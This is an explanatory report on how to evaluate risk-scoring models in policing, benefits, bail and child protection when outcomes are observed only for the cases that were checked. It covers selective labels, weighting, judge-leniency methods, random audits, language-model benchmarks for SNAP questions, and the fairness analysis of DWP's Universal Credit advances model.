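Patrols also create part of the record. Victims and witnesses make about 80% of crime reports and officers on the scene make about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). Officers must produce a much larger share of drug possession reports, since there is no victim to call the police. Two kinds of drug possession were among the seven most common categories in Plainfield's crime reports. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries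 in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) calls arrest a particularly bad proxy for offences that police discover themselves, for instance by stopping and searching people.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models what happens when software learns from such records. In the model, a lottery decides which of two districts the only officer visits each day. Each district has one ticket for every incident on record there, and it gets another whenever the officer sees a crime there.

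Suppose a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in district A and 11% of the time in district B. Recorded crimes accumulate slightly faster in B, so the software sends the officer there more often, which adds still more recorded crimes. In the long run the officer goes only to B. If the two rates are equal, each district's share of visits settles at a level that depends on the starting counts and on luck, and the software never detects that the rates are the same.

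Calls from residents weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is there. The table shows the long-run split between the same two districts under the researchers' formula, assuming that residents' reports also follow the true rates.

| Weight of officers' own discoveries in the record | Visits to A (10%) | Visits to B (11%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| Half | 46.4% | 53.6% |
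| Nine tenths | 37.6% | 62.4% |
| All | 0% | 100% |

On these figures, the loop barely matters for burglary, which victims usually report, but matters a great deal for drug offences. The model is simple, with one officer and two districts. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) uses a more detailed model, with 40 officers in a simulated Baltimore, and its patrols were also less evenly spread after 300 days than on the first day. The study could also calculate what share of all crimes the police detected, because the total number of crimes in a simulation is known.

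Real cities have no count of all crimes, including unreported ones. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes looking for areas whose pattern of reports differs from that of similar areas. An auditor can use the method to decide where to look, but it does not estimate how much crime goes unreported.

### Answer keys for benefit questions

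Claimants and their advisers now also ask questions to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are built on language models. Testing the answers seems to require no outcome data. For example, the law determines whether a cash gift counts as income, so an evaluator can write an answer key from the regulations and score the model against it.

The United States has several such tests for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), or food stamps. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) presents 770 multiple-choice questions about California's version of the programme. The topics come from federal data on the errors that reviewers find in real cases. A language model drafted the questions, and two experienced auditors confirmed each answer.

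Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) comes closer to a real enquiry. For each of its 459 questions from across the country, a second language model plays the claimant and gives details when the tested model asks, and a third marks the conversation against about seven criteria that SNAP experts validated. In October 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, met 76.9% of the criteria. The marking model agreed with human experts on 80.6% of the criteria in a sample. Scores also depend heavily on how the test is set up. Without web search or follow-up questions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 53.1% on Vals AI's first version and 36.6% on the revised one.

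A British counterpart is CitizenQuery-UK. The Open Data Institute, a research body, generated more than 22,000 questions for it and took the answers from the government's website. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrongly answered that users needed a court order to add a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate.

These tests measure whether a model can apply published rules to stated facts. They are useful because a model that fails them should not be advising anyone. But the facts in a test question are true by construction. In the Robodebt example, a model could correctly state that the law requires actual fortnightly earnings and still have no way to determine what the woman earned in March.

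Outsiders also lack access to some of the rules. Vals AI found that models did badly on questions that depended on a state or local office's procedures, which often appear only in internal manuals. Without the manuals, outsiders can neither write the right answer nor check the model's, so they depend on the agency that holds them, just as they do for outcome data. The questions also come disproportionately from California and New York, and few deal with immigration status. Published questions may also have been in a model's training data, so Gosciak's team withheld 270 when it released its own as *SNAP scenarios*.

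An evaluation can also test the person who reads the answer. Gosciak and colleagues gave 45 of their questions to each of 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities. One group answered without suggestions, and the others saw suggestions that the researchers had set to be right between 53% and 100% of the time.

| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
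| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Caseworkers who received almost perfect suggestions still got about a quarter of the questions wrong, because they often did not follow good advice. On the hard questions, they were only 65% accurate even when every suggestion was right. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy on the easiest questions by two thirds. A model's score on an answer key therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of the office that uses it.

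These caseworkers only help people apply, and a government official decides each claim. To find out whether households received the right amount, an evaluator has to establish what each household in the decided cases earned and who lived in it. The auditors who checked the 770 answers do this in their regular jobs.

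## What can be inferred when only some cases have outcomes?

Auditors can establish what a household earned only if they open its case, and agencies rarely choose cases at random. Statisticians have several methods for reasoning from the examined cases to the rest. These methods give less precise answers when the evaluator assumes less about how staff chose the cases.

### The selective-labels problem

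Let X be everything on record about a claim when the model scores it. Y is the outcome, 1 if the claim is wrong and 0 if it is correct. S is 1 if the agency examined the claim and 0 if not. The agency knows X for every claim but Y only where S = 1.

S depends partly on X, since staff read the claim form and may follow the model's flag. It usually also depends on things that nobody recorded, such as a neighbour's tip-off or an evasive answer on the telephone. Two claims with identical records can therefore carry different risks, depending on whether staff opened them:

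P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1) ≠ P(Y = 1 | X, S = 0)

Suppose 200 claims have the same records. Staff open 50 of them after tip-offs and find that 30 are wrong. Of the 150 that nobody opens, 15 are wrong. A model trained on the opened claims will estimate a 60% risk of error for all 200, although the true figure is 22.5%. Testing the model on more claims that staff opened after tip-offs won't reveal the mistake, because 60% is correct for those.

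Measured accuracy can mislead even when staff act only on what is in the record. If they mostly open claims from self-employed people, the agency learns how accurate the model is for the self-employed, but the model may be much less accurate for pensioners.

Courts see how defendants behave on bail only if they release them, and banks see whether borrowers repay only if they make the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this difficulty using bail as its example. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) links it to 1983 work in medical statistics on "verification bias", which arises when doctors give the definitive test only to some patients. If those are mainly the patients with a positive first test, the first test will seem to miss very few people who have the disease.

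### Bounds on recall

In the running example, the agency investigated all 1,000 flagged claims, found 300 wrong and never looked at the other 9,000. If m of those 9,000 are wrong, then

recall = 300 / (300 + m)

Without further assumptions, m can be anything from 0 to 9,000. Recall is therefore between about 3% (300/9,300) and 100%, and the base rate is between 3% and 93%.

The range narrows a little under the mild assumption that the model does no worse than a lottery. The error rate among unflagged claims is then at most 30%, the rate among flagged claims, so m is at most 2,700 and recall is at least 10%. Drawing 1,000 claims by lot would also give an expected recall of 10%, so the assumption adds no evidence that the model is useful.

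Comparisons between models can be much more precise. Suppose two models each pick 500 of the 1,000 investigated claims. The first catches 220 wrong claims and the second catches 180. Both recalls are unknown but have the same denominator, so the first model's recall is 22% higher whatever m is.

This works because both candidates stay within the investigated claims. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the difficulty that arises otherwise, using his experience as a consultant to a company that made small loans. The company could check repayment on loans that its officers had made and the model would have refused, but it had no outcomes for loans that the model would have made and the officers had refused, because those loans never existed.

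The same applies to a new fraud model that flags 1,000 claims, of which staff have already checked 800 and found 270 wrong. Its precision is between 27% and 47%, depending on how many of the other 200 are wrong. The width of that range, 20 points, equals the share of flagged claims that nobody has checked.

Researchers are now studying what can be inferred under assumptions of intermediate strength. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives bounds on how accurate and fair an algorithm can be when the judges who decided past cases knew more than the record shows. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) gives an upper bound on a model's error in the full population, using whichever variables behind the selection were recorded. The bound held up well in experiments even when only one such variable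 was available. The paper also suggests checking the bound by seeing how well the recorded variables predict who was selected, though so far the evidence for this check comes from synthetic data.

### Weighting the checked cases

Sometimes staff open files that the model did not flag. An evaluator can then let each checked claim stand in for similar claims that nobody checked. This is inverse-probability weighting. If π(X) is the probability that staff check a claim with record X, each checked claim gets the weight 1/π(X). With F = 1 for flagged claims, and with both sums running over the checked claims only,

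recall ≈ Σ F × Y / π(X) ÷ Σ Y / π(X)

Suppose staff checked 180 unflagged claims in addition to the 1,000 flagged ones.

| Claims | Number | Checked | Found wrong | Weight | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Not flagged, self-employed | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Not flagged, everyone else | 8,000 | 80 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,180 | 311 | | 500 |

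Without weights, the model seems to have caught 300 of 311 wrong claims, a recall of 96%. With weights, it caught 300 of about 500, or 60%.

The estimate is fragile because a fifth of the total comes from one claim with a weight of 100. Estimated recall would be 75% if staff had found no wrong claims among those 80, and 50% if they had found two.

Weighting works only under two conditions. First, every kind of claim must have some chance of being checked, since no weight can make up for a kind that staff never open. Second, once the evaluator takes X into account, the choice of which claims to check must be unrelated to whether they are wrong. Statisticians call such outcomes "missing at random". If staff opened the 100 self-employed files because of tip-offs, the 900 they left unopened are probably less likely to be wrong. The weighted total is then too high and the estimate of recall too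 low. The evaluator can't tell from the agency's own data whether the unopened files differ in this way.

The doubly robust estimator adds a second safeguard. It starts from an outcome model m(X), which predicts the chance that a claim with record X is wrong, and corrects the predictions with the weighted errors on the checked claims:

estimated share wrong = average over all claims of [ m(X) + (S / π(X)) × (Y − m(X)) ]

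The estimate is correct if either the outcome model or the weights are correct. Suppose the outcome model wrongly gives every unflagged claim a 5% risk. It then predicts 400 wrong claims among the 8,000 in the third row, and four among the 80 that were checked. Staff found only one, so the model predicted three too many. Multiplying those three by the weight of 100 gives 300, and subtracting 300 from 400 gives 100, the same answer as before. If instead the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the model's errors on the checked claims average out to zero, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate.

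It is not correct if staff acted on unrecorded information, because that makes both parts wrong. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) has the same limit, but extends the method to a population with no outcomes at all, such as a county about to adopt a model built elsewhere.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when all the information staff used is recorded. If experienced staff always dismiss a certain kind of case, no case of that kind has a label. The paper proposes treating the experts' agreement as evidence. Where nearly every expert would dismiss a case, the evaluator fills in the missing label as "nothing wrong". This makes good use of what staff know, but if staff share a mistake, the filled-in labels will repeat it.

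### Lenient and strict decision-makers

Another group of methods can be used despite unrecorded information, provided that several officials decide similar cases and some are more lenient than others. The standard example is bail courts, where defendants are often assigned to judges according to the day and place of arrest, so judges in the same court see comparable defendants. When a lenient judge releases people whom a strict colleague would have held, the court finds out how those people behave.

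Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in leniency between judges in a technique called contraction. Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 comparable defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 240 fail, meaning they miss court or get arrested. The strict judge releases 750, of whom 180 fail. To test a model at the strict judge's release rate, the evaluator takes the lenient judge's 900 releases and, on paper, jails the 150 people with the highest risk scores. If 90 of those 150 had failed, 750 releases and 150 failures remain. The model would have had 30 fewer failures than the strict judge with the same number of releases.

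Contraction cannot test a release rate above the most lenient judge's. It also assumes the model would have jailed the same 100 defendants as the lenient judge, although the model might have released some of them and jailed others instead. D'Amour points out that an evaluator can get tighter bounds by combining the outcomes from two sets of decisions than by using only the more lenient set.

The best-known application is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on New York City defendants and compared its choices with those of the judges. In their simulation, following the model cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. They use "crime" loosely to include missed court dates. They used contraction to support the result, but the simulation also had to estimate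 outcomes for jailed defendants from those of similar people whom judges had released.

#### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) uses differences between judges to estimate the base rate. Its data cover 595,186 New York cases heard by 268 judges from November 2008 to November 2013. Judges received defendants more or less at random, so if one judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among her defendants would be the base rate for all defendants. No judge did, so the economists plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, and extended the curve to a release rate of 100%.

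Among defendants whom judges released, 27% of white defendants and 34% of Black defendants missed court or were arrested again. The corrected estimates for all defendants, including those in jail, were 34.6% and 43.6%.

Once they had the base rates, the economists could compare defendants with the same risk. A machine-learning model that was not given defendants' race still recommended releasing white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than equally risky Black defendants. The same comparison on released defendants alone gave a figure 1.2 points lower, so ignoring the missing outcomes would have made this particular measure only slightly less accurate. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2021) attributes two thirds of the gap between judges' release rates for white and Black defendants to unequal treatment of people with the same risk.

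Selection mattered more for accuracy. In a follow-up, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), the same economists trained one model only on released defendants and another on the corrected estimates for all defendants. The correction reduced the average squared error by about 12.5%, and almost all of that gain remained when they also removed the racial disparity. The published version (2025) reports the same pattern.

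These results come from a system that releases about 73% of defendants, so most outcomes are recorded and the curve needs only a short extension. Some judges release 85% or more. If a judge releases 85% and 30% of those defendants fail, the base rate must be between 25.5% and 40.5%, whatever the shape of the curve. A benefits office that checks one claim in ten would have to extend its curve from 10% to 100%, and its estimate could be almost anything.

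The method also assumes that judges affect misconduct only by releasing or detaining people. A judge who frightens defendants into appearing in court would distort the curve.

Arnold and colleagues suggest that other decision-makers, including benefits examiners, could provide the same kind of variation. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) extends the idea from testing models to training them. But agencies often replace varied human judgement with a single threshold, as DWP does for advances, which leaves no lenient officials to learn from. Weighting fails too, because the probability of a check is either one or zero, apart from other fraud controls and any random checks.

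*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the case where a model's score determines which outcomes the agency will see next. It describes retraining on only the accepted cases as the naive solution. A model retrained this way never gets labels for the kinds of cases it already rejects.

### A trial with unknown outcomes in both arms

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used an experiment to get around the missing outcomes. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. In about half of 1,891 hearings, chosen at random, the judge also received the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores risk from age and criminal history.

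An error here means either releasing someone on a signature who then fails, or demanding cash from someone who would have behaved well without it. The second kind is invisible. But write r for the share of defendants who got a signature release and then failed, c for the share who got cash bail, and b for the unknown share who would fail if everyone got a signature release. Of those with cash bail, b − r would have failed, so the judge demanded cash needlessly from c − (b − r). The total error rate is

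r + c − (b − r) = 2r + c − b

Random assignment makes b the same in both halves of the trial, so it cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one error rate from the other. The evaluator could therefore measure whether the PSA changed the judge's error rate without knowing the rate itself. The only extra condition is that defendants behave the same whether or not the judge saw a score.

Showing the judge the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) recommendation made almost no difference to how often the judge demanded cash bail, which was 25.6% of hearings with the recommendation and 25.2% without it. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30% of the hearings where it was withheld and about 25% of those where the judge saw it.

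The trial had no arm in which the PSA decided alone, so the researchers could only put bounds on how it would have done. The bounds were still informative because the PSA was harsher than the judge. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of hearings. The only cases in doubt were those where it recommended a signature release and the judge demanded cash, which made up fewer than one in ten hearings. The PSA alone made significantly more errors than the judge on missed hearings and new violent crime. A language model also did worse than the judge.

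This seems to contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, but the two studies tested different things. The New York simulation used a model to rank defendants and released as many as the judges did. The PSA turns a few facts into points, and a fixed formula turned those points into recommendations stricter than the judge's own decisions. The New York simulation also assumed that somebody would follow the model, but the judge in Dane County often did not follow the PSA.

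### When the decision changes the outcome

Checking a benefit claim doesn't change whether it was wrong, but in child protection, schooling and medicine, acting on a case can change the outcome, as when a flagged pupil graduates because a tutor helped.

Statisticians give each case two potential outcomes, Y⁰ if the agency does nothing and Y¹ if it acts. The agency observes only one of them. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) applies this to child-abuse hotlines, which take more than 4.1 million calls a year in the United States. A call worker decides whether to open an investigation, and the recorded outcome is whether someone reports the family again within six months. To decide whom to investigate, the worker needs to know how likely another report is if nobody steps in, which is the risk under Y⁰.

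Suppose an agency receives 1,000 calls, each about a different family. Of the 500 families in crisis, 40% would be reported again if left alone, but only 10% if investigated. Call workers investigate 400 of them. Of the other 500 families, 20% would be reported again whatever the agency does, and call workers investigate 100.

In the files, 16% of the families in crisis were reported again, compared with 20% of the others. A model trained on these records would rank the families in crisis as the safer group. An agency that followed this ranking would stop investigating the families it was helping.

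The records also mislead anyone who tests a better model. Here are three evaluations of a model that correctly flags the 500 families in crisis:

| Evaluation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All calls, with recorded outcomes | 16% | 44% |
| Only the calls that nobody investigated | 40% | 33% |
| Calls that nobody investigated, with weights | 40% | 67% |

The last row gives the true figures for a world without investigations. The first row is wrong because the agency's help made many correct warnings look like false alarms. The second row uses the right outcome but includes too few families in crisis, because the agency investigated most of them. Weighting corrects this by counting each uninvestigated family in crisis five times and each other uninvestigated family 1.25 times.

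Coston and colleagues recommend the doubly robust version of this calculation. It assumes that investigating one family has no effect on another. It also assumes that every kind of case has some chance of not being investigated, so they suggest dropping cases that call workers are almost certain to investigate. Finally, it assumes that the record contains everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. They argue that this last assumption may be reasonable for hotlines because the data capture most of what call workers use, but they accept that nobody can test it. It could fail if, for example, a call worker hears a child screaming in the background and doesn't record it.

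Adjusting a model for fairness by equalizing two groups' error rates on the recorded outcomes can also widen the gap between the groups' error rates on Y⁰, as it did in their experiments.

Knowing Y⁰ is enough if the agency wants to act on the riskiest cases, as is usual in child protection. An employment office may care more about who would gain most from a training course, which requires estimating the difference between Y¹ and Y⁰. Even a good estimate helps only if staff use it. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool suggesting the most effective programme for each job-seeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

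Weighting cannot make up for missing outcomes when the decision prevents anyone from observing them for a whole class of cases. Doctors who judge that a patient will not wake after a cardiac arrest may withdraw life support, and nobody can then learn whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) proposes splitting such patients by whether their outcome is certain. The evaluator uses ordinary accuracy measures for patients with certain outcomes and, for the rest, compares the model's predictions with experts' estimates of what would have happened.

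A child-protection office could do something similar for children it removed from home, by asking experienced caseworkers to estimate what would have happened if the children had stayed. That is better than leaving those children out of the test, since they are the ones staff worried about most. But the estimates would come from the same profession that decided on the removals, so a model could score well by repeating caseworkers' mistakes.

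## What does checking cases at random add?

Weighting and doubly robust estimates are biased if staff used unrecorded information to choose which cases to open. Choosing cases at random avoids this problem because that information can't affect the choice.

### Drawing 300 claims by lot

Suppose the agency in the running example, having found 300 wrong claims among the 1,000 flagged ones, now draws 300 of the 9,000 unflagged claims by lot, investigates them as thoroughly as the flagged ones and finds six wrong. Every claim had one chance in 30 of selection, so each wrong claim stands for 30, and the agency estimates that the model missed 180. That gives

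recall ≈ 300 / (300 + 180) = 62.5%

Without the random checks, recall could have been anything from 3% to 100%. The same figures give a base rate of 4.8% (480 wrong claims in 10,000).

Another draw would have picked a different 300 claims, perhaps with three wrong ones or ten. Statisticians describe this element of luck with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in at least 95 samples out of 100. For six wrong claims in 300, the interval runs from 0.74% to 4.3% of the unflagged claims. That means between 66 and 387 missed claims and a recall between 44% and 82%. (The true number in the example was 200, for a recall of 60%.)

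More checks narrow the interval, but slowly. In this table the share of wrong claims stays at 2%.

| Unflagged claims checked | Found wrong | Estimated recall | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 62.5% | 32% to 93% |
| 300 | 6 | 62.5% | 44% to 82% |
| 1,200 | 24 | 62.5% | 53% to 72% |

The width of the interval around the estimate of missed claims depends mainly on how many wrong claims the checks find. The typical error, as a share of the estimate, is roughly one divided by the square root of that number, so about 41% for six wrong claims and 20% for 24. To halve the interval, the agency has to do four times as many checks. The size of the caseload hardly matters, since a sample of 300 gives almost as good an estimate of the error rate among 900,000 claims as among 9,000.

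A sample with no errors also puts a lower limit on the model's recall. If all 300 claims were in order, the agency could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged claims were wrong. At that limit, the model would have missed about 90 wrong claims, and its recall would be about 77%.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. Suppose 30 of the 300 claimants never reply and investigators have no other way to settle their claims. The number of wrong claims in the sample could then be anywhere from 6 to 36, and recall could be as low as 22%. Michigan's MiDAS treated a failure to reply as fraud, and an evaluator who counts all such claims as correct makes the opposite mistake. Well-run programmes therefore work hard to get the facts from someone other than the claimant.

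### The samples that benefit agencies already draw

In the United States, each state's unemployment agency draws a random sample of paid claims every week under a federal programme called Benefit Accuracy Measurement. Investigators question the claimant and ask employers what the person earned and why the job ended. The agencies also sample refused claims, which helps them find people they wrongly turned away.

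Food assistance (SNAP) has a similar system. States draw cases at random every month, and state reviewers interview the household and confirm its circumstances with employers, landlords and other agencies. Federal reviewers then repeat some of the reviews. This matters because a state with a high error rate can owe the federal government money, which gives it a reason to find few errors. The US Department of Agriculture published no national error rate for 2015 and 2016 because it had found many states' figures unreliable. The tax authority also audits some returns at random, and outside researchers have used those audits to study racial disparities in who gets audited.

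Britain's Department for Work and Pensions samples five or six benefits each year to measure overpayments, according to the *Report on Accounts* (2026) by the National Audit Office, the country's public spending auditor. The benefits the department measured for 2025–26 made up 91% of its benefit spending. For the others, it reuses an old rate or, if it has never measured the benefit, borrows the rate of a similar one. The 2025–26 sample put overpayments of Universal Credit at 8.5% of spending, down from 9.7% a year earlier.

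Classifying a randomly drawn claim still requires human judgement. DWP counts an overpayment as fraud if it suspects that the claimant meant to mislead, and as claimant error if it does not. The National Audit Office has disputed some of these labels since 2018–19. When a claimant misreports income from another benefit, DWP sometimes classes this as claimant error even though it has the correct figure in its own records, but the auditor thinks the error is DWP's.

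Investigators need not ask about everything, because employers report wages to the tax authority, which passes them on to DWP in real time. DWP's Peter Schofield told a parliamentary hearing that overpayments on employees' earnings were "virtually zero" as a result (Public Accounts Committee, *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25*, hearing transcript, 2025). Robodebt failed because it lacked this kind of information. The errors that remain mostly concern self-employed income, savings and undeclared partners, which no employer reports.

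#### Testing a model on an existing sample

An agency that has already investigated a random sample of claims can use it to test a model without investigating anybody new. It runs the model on the sampled claims, using the data as they stood before the investigation, and counts how many of the incorrect claims score above the threshold. Investigators found that 24% of the Universal Credit claims in DWP's 2024–25 sample were incorrect. At that rate, a sample of 2,000 would contain 480 incorrect claims, enough to measure a recall of 60% to within about four percentage points.

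The same sample can test any number of rival models, including one that flags claims the agency would never have opened. D'Amour's lender could not run that test. DWP has a good opportunity to use the method now, because it is testing a model that picks existing Universal Credit claims for review (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026).

Such a test has to use the same definition of an error throughout. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes Targeted Case Review, a large programme in which staff review Universal Credit claims, most of them selected by simple rules. In 2024–25 reviewers found 20% of these claims incorrect, compared with the 24% in the random sample. At face value, DWP would have found errors at a higher rate by choosing claims at random.

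DWP replied that the two figures are hard to compare, because the random sample counts any error of 10p or more and the targeted reviews look for larger ones. That is reasonable, but it also means the published figures don't show whether the rules are better than chance. Targeted Case Review includes some randomly selected claims, so DWP could test this by comparing them with the targeted claims in the same programme, under the same definition of error.

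### The Universal Credit advances model

Along with the requests its advances model flags, DWP sends staff a random sample of low-scoring ones, and holds the payment on each until they decide. Staff can't tell the two groups apart. If they knew which requests the model had flagged for suspected fraud, they might look harder at those and refuse more of them, which would make the model seem better than it is.

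The ratio of 2.9, which DWP's public record of the tool rounds to "around 3 times", compares the fraud rate among flagged requests with the rate in a random control group. According to the fairness assessment, this group combines low-scoring and high-scoring requests "in equal proportions". If that meant equal numbers, half the control group would be flagged requests, so its fraud rate would be at least half the rate among flagged requests and the ratio could not exceed two except by chance. DWP must therefore have sampled the same fraction of low-scoring and high-scoring requests, weighted the results, or compared the flagged requests with the low-scoring ones alone.

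If the control group represents all requests, the ratio is precision divided by base rate. Since precision × share of cases flagged = recall × base rate, it follows that

recall = 2.9 × share of requests flagged

The public record omits the scale of the model's use on the ground that publishing it could help criminals. But DWP's fairness tables show that the model's flagging rate was 49.24 times as high for requests from people aged 66 and over as for requests from people aged 35 to 44. The model cannot have flagged more than 100% of the older group's requests, so it flagged at most about 2% of the younger group's.

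The tables also give the rate for every other age group relative to the 35-to-44s, who made the most requests. Whatever the exact age mix, the model cannot have flagged more than about 4% of all requests. Its recall in 2024–25 was therefore no more than about 12%, and this limit is nearly the same if DWP compared flagged requests only with low-scoring ones. Even the earlier estimate from the number of refusals, that the model caught a sixth of the fraud if one request in 100 was fraudulent, now looks too high.

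DWP does not necessarily pay out the other 88%, because it has other controls on advances. In his letter of December 2025, Schofield credited DWP's controls as a whole with indirectly preventing a much larger volume of fraud than the model had caught. The figures also describe the model before the retraining DWP promised. DWP has since sent Parliament a newer assessment of the model's effectiveness, dated 10 July 2026, which is the subject of the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

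#### What a refusal proves

All these figures use a caseworker's refusal to pay as the label. Because caseworkers don't know which requests the model flagged, they should make similar mistakes in the flagged and control groups, but these mistakes can still distort the ratio. Suppose 10% of flagged requests and 2% of all requests are fraudulent, so the true ratio is five. If caseworkers catch every fraud but also refuse 2% of honest requests, they refuse 11.8% of the flagged requests and just under 4% of the control group. The measured ratio is then about three, which understates how well the model finds fraud.

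Missed frauds can have the opposite effect. If the most convincing fraudsters get low scores and also get past the caseworker, the control group seems to contain less fraud than it does, and the model looks better than it is. Investigating some control cases more thoroughly, with calls to landlords and banks, would show which kind of mistake is more common.

DWP may mean something like this when it distinguishes the control group from a formal programme of random enquiries, which it lacks for advances. DWP must know what share of the control group its staff refused, since it used that share to calculate the 2.9 figure. A formal programme would presumably be larger and more thorough, and would publish the fraud rate itself.

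Schofield put the model's direct savings at less than £5.0 million over three years, and the National Audit Office gives £4.4 million. The latter is about £630 for each of the roughly 7,000 refused requests, slightly more than the average advance. DWP could not give the auditor an estimate of what the model costs because it cannot separate that from its other spending on data analysis, so it is not known whether the model saves money overall.

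#### The fairness test

DWP looked for unfair treatment by comparing how often the model flagged requests from different groups of claimants, and how often caseworkers then refused the flagged requests. British equality law protects nine characteristics, including race, sex and disability. DWP analyses one of these only if it has data for at least 70% of the people concerned, because those who answer its optional equality questions may differ from those who don't. Too few of the flagged claimants had answered, so only age met this threshold, since everyone gives a date of birth when claiming. DWP also analysed three characteristics that the law does not protect in the form DWP records them.

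| Group | Compared with | Relative chance of a flag | Relative chance that staff refused a flagged request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

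The figures for the oldest group come from only 0.1% of requests, because people over 65 can rarely claim Universal Credit. But the results for 55-to-65s are a real problem for DWP. The model flagged them almost three times as often as 35-to-44s, and those flags were just over half as likely to be correct.

DWP regards a result as good if the model flags a group more often than its comparison group and staff also refuse it more often, or if both happen less often. Couples passed this test because they were flagged slightly less often than single people and refused less often. But flags on couples were right only a quarter as often as flags on single people. The test misses this because it ignores the size of the differences.

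The table also can't show whether the model misses more fraud in some groups than in others, because the second ratio covers only flagged requests. The control group could show this only if it were large. If staff refuse 1% of low-scoring requests, DWP would have to check about 1,000 of them in each group to find ten refusals.

DWP had done a similar analysis in early 2024 but kept it private until the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it through a freedom of information request. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The 2025 assessment is more cautious about marital status and disability, because living as a couple is not the same as marriage and a reported illness is not the same as a disability in law.

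The IMA, the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, also looked into nationality. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) records that the IMA saw classified data from DWP, was satisfied that the model doesn't use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor, and decided to take no further action. But a model can still single out foreigners through a factor that correlates with nationality, as the Dutch model did with the citizen service number. The published ratio covers all non-UK nationals, so it cannot show how EU citizens in particular fare.

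Outsiders still find it hard to get figures. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what share staff had upheld and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The government replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that DWP does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures. The reply seems to depend on a distinction between an investigation and the check that a caseworker makes before paying an advance.

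### Showing the score at random

Random checks can show how often a model is right, but not whether staff make better decisions when they have its score. An agency can test that by randomising access to the score and comparing results with and without it. This test doesn't require the agency to investigate anyone it would otherwise have left alone.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial in child-protection work in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, that covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors, who decide which cases need closer attention, received a risk score along with the usual case records.

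With access to the score, more of the children whom the model rated at highest risk went into foster care and more received services, while decisions about lower-risk children changed little. Later referrals for maltreatment fell. But the judge in the Dane County trial hardly changed his or her decisions when shown a recommendation, so evidence that one score helps in one office is a poor guide to whether another will help elsewhere.

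The trial could measure foster placements, services and new referrals, because the agencies involved record them, but not abuse that nobody reported. The unreported abuse would not distort the comparison if the same share of abuse were reported with and without the score. For example, if 40% of abuse leads to a referral in both groups, a quarter fewer referrals would mean a quarter less abuse.

But the score changed how the county treated families, and this may have changed what got reported. A family that receives services meets more professionals, who may notice and report more, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was. A child in foster care can no longer be the subject of a report about abuse at home, so the record of later referrals looks equally good whether the removal protected a child in danger or harmed one who was safe. The trial cannot separate the two because nobody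 observes what would have happened if the child had stayed at home.

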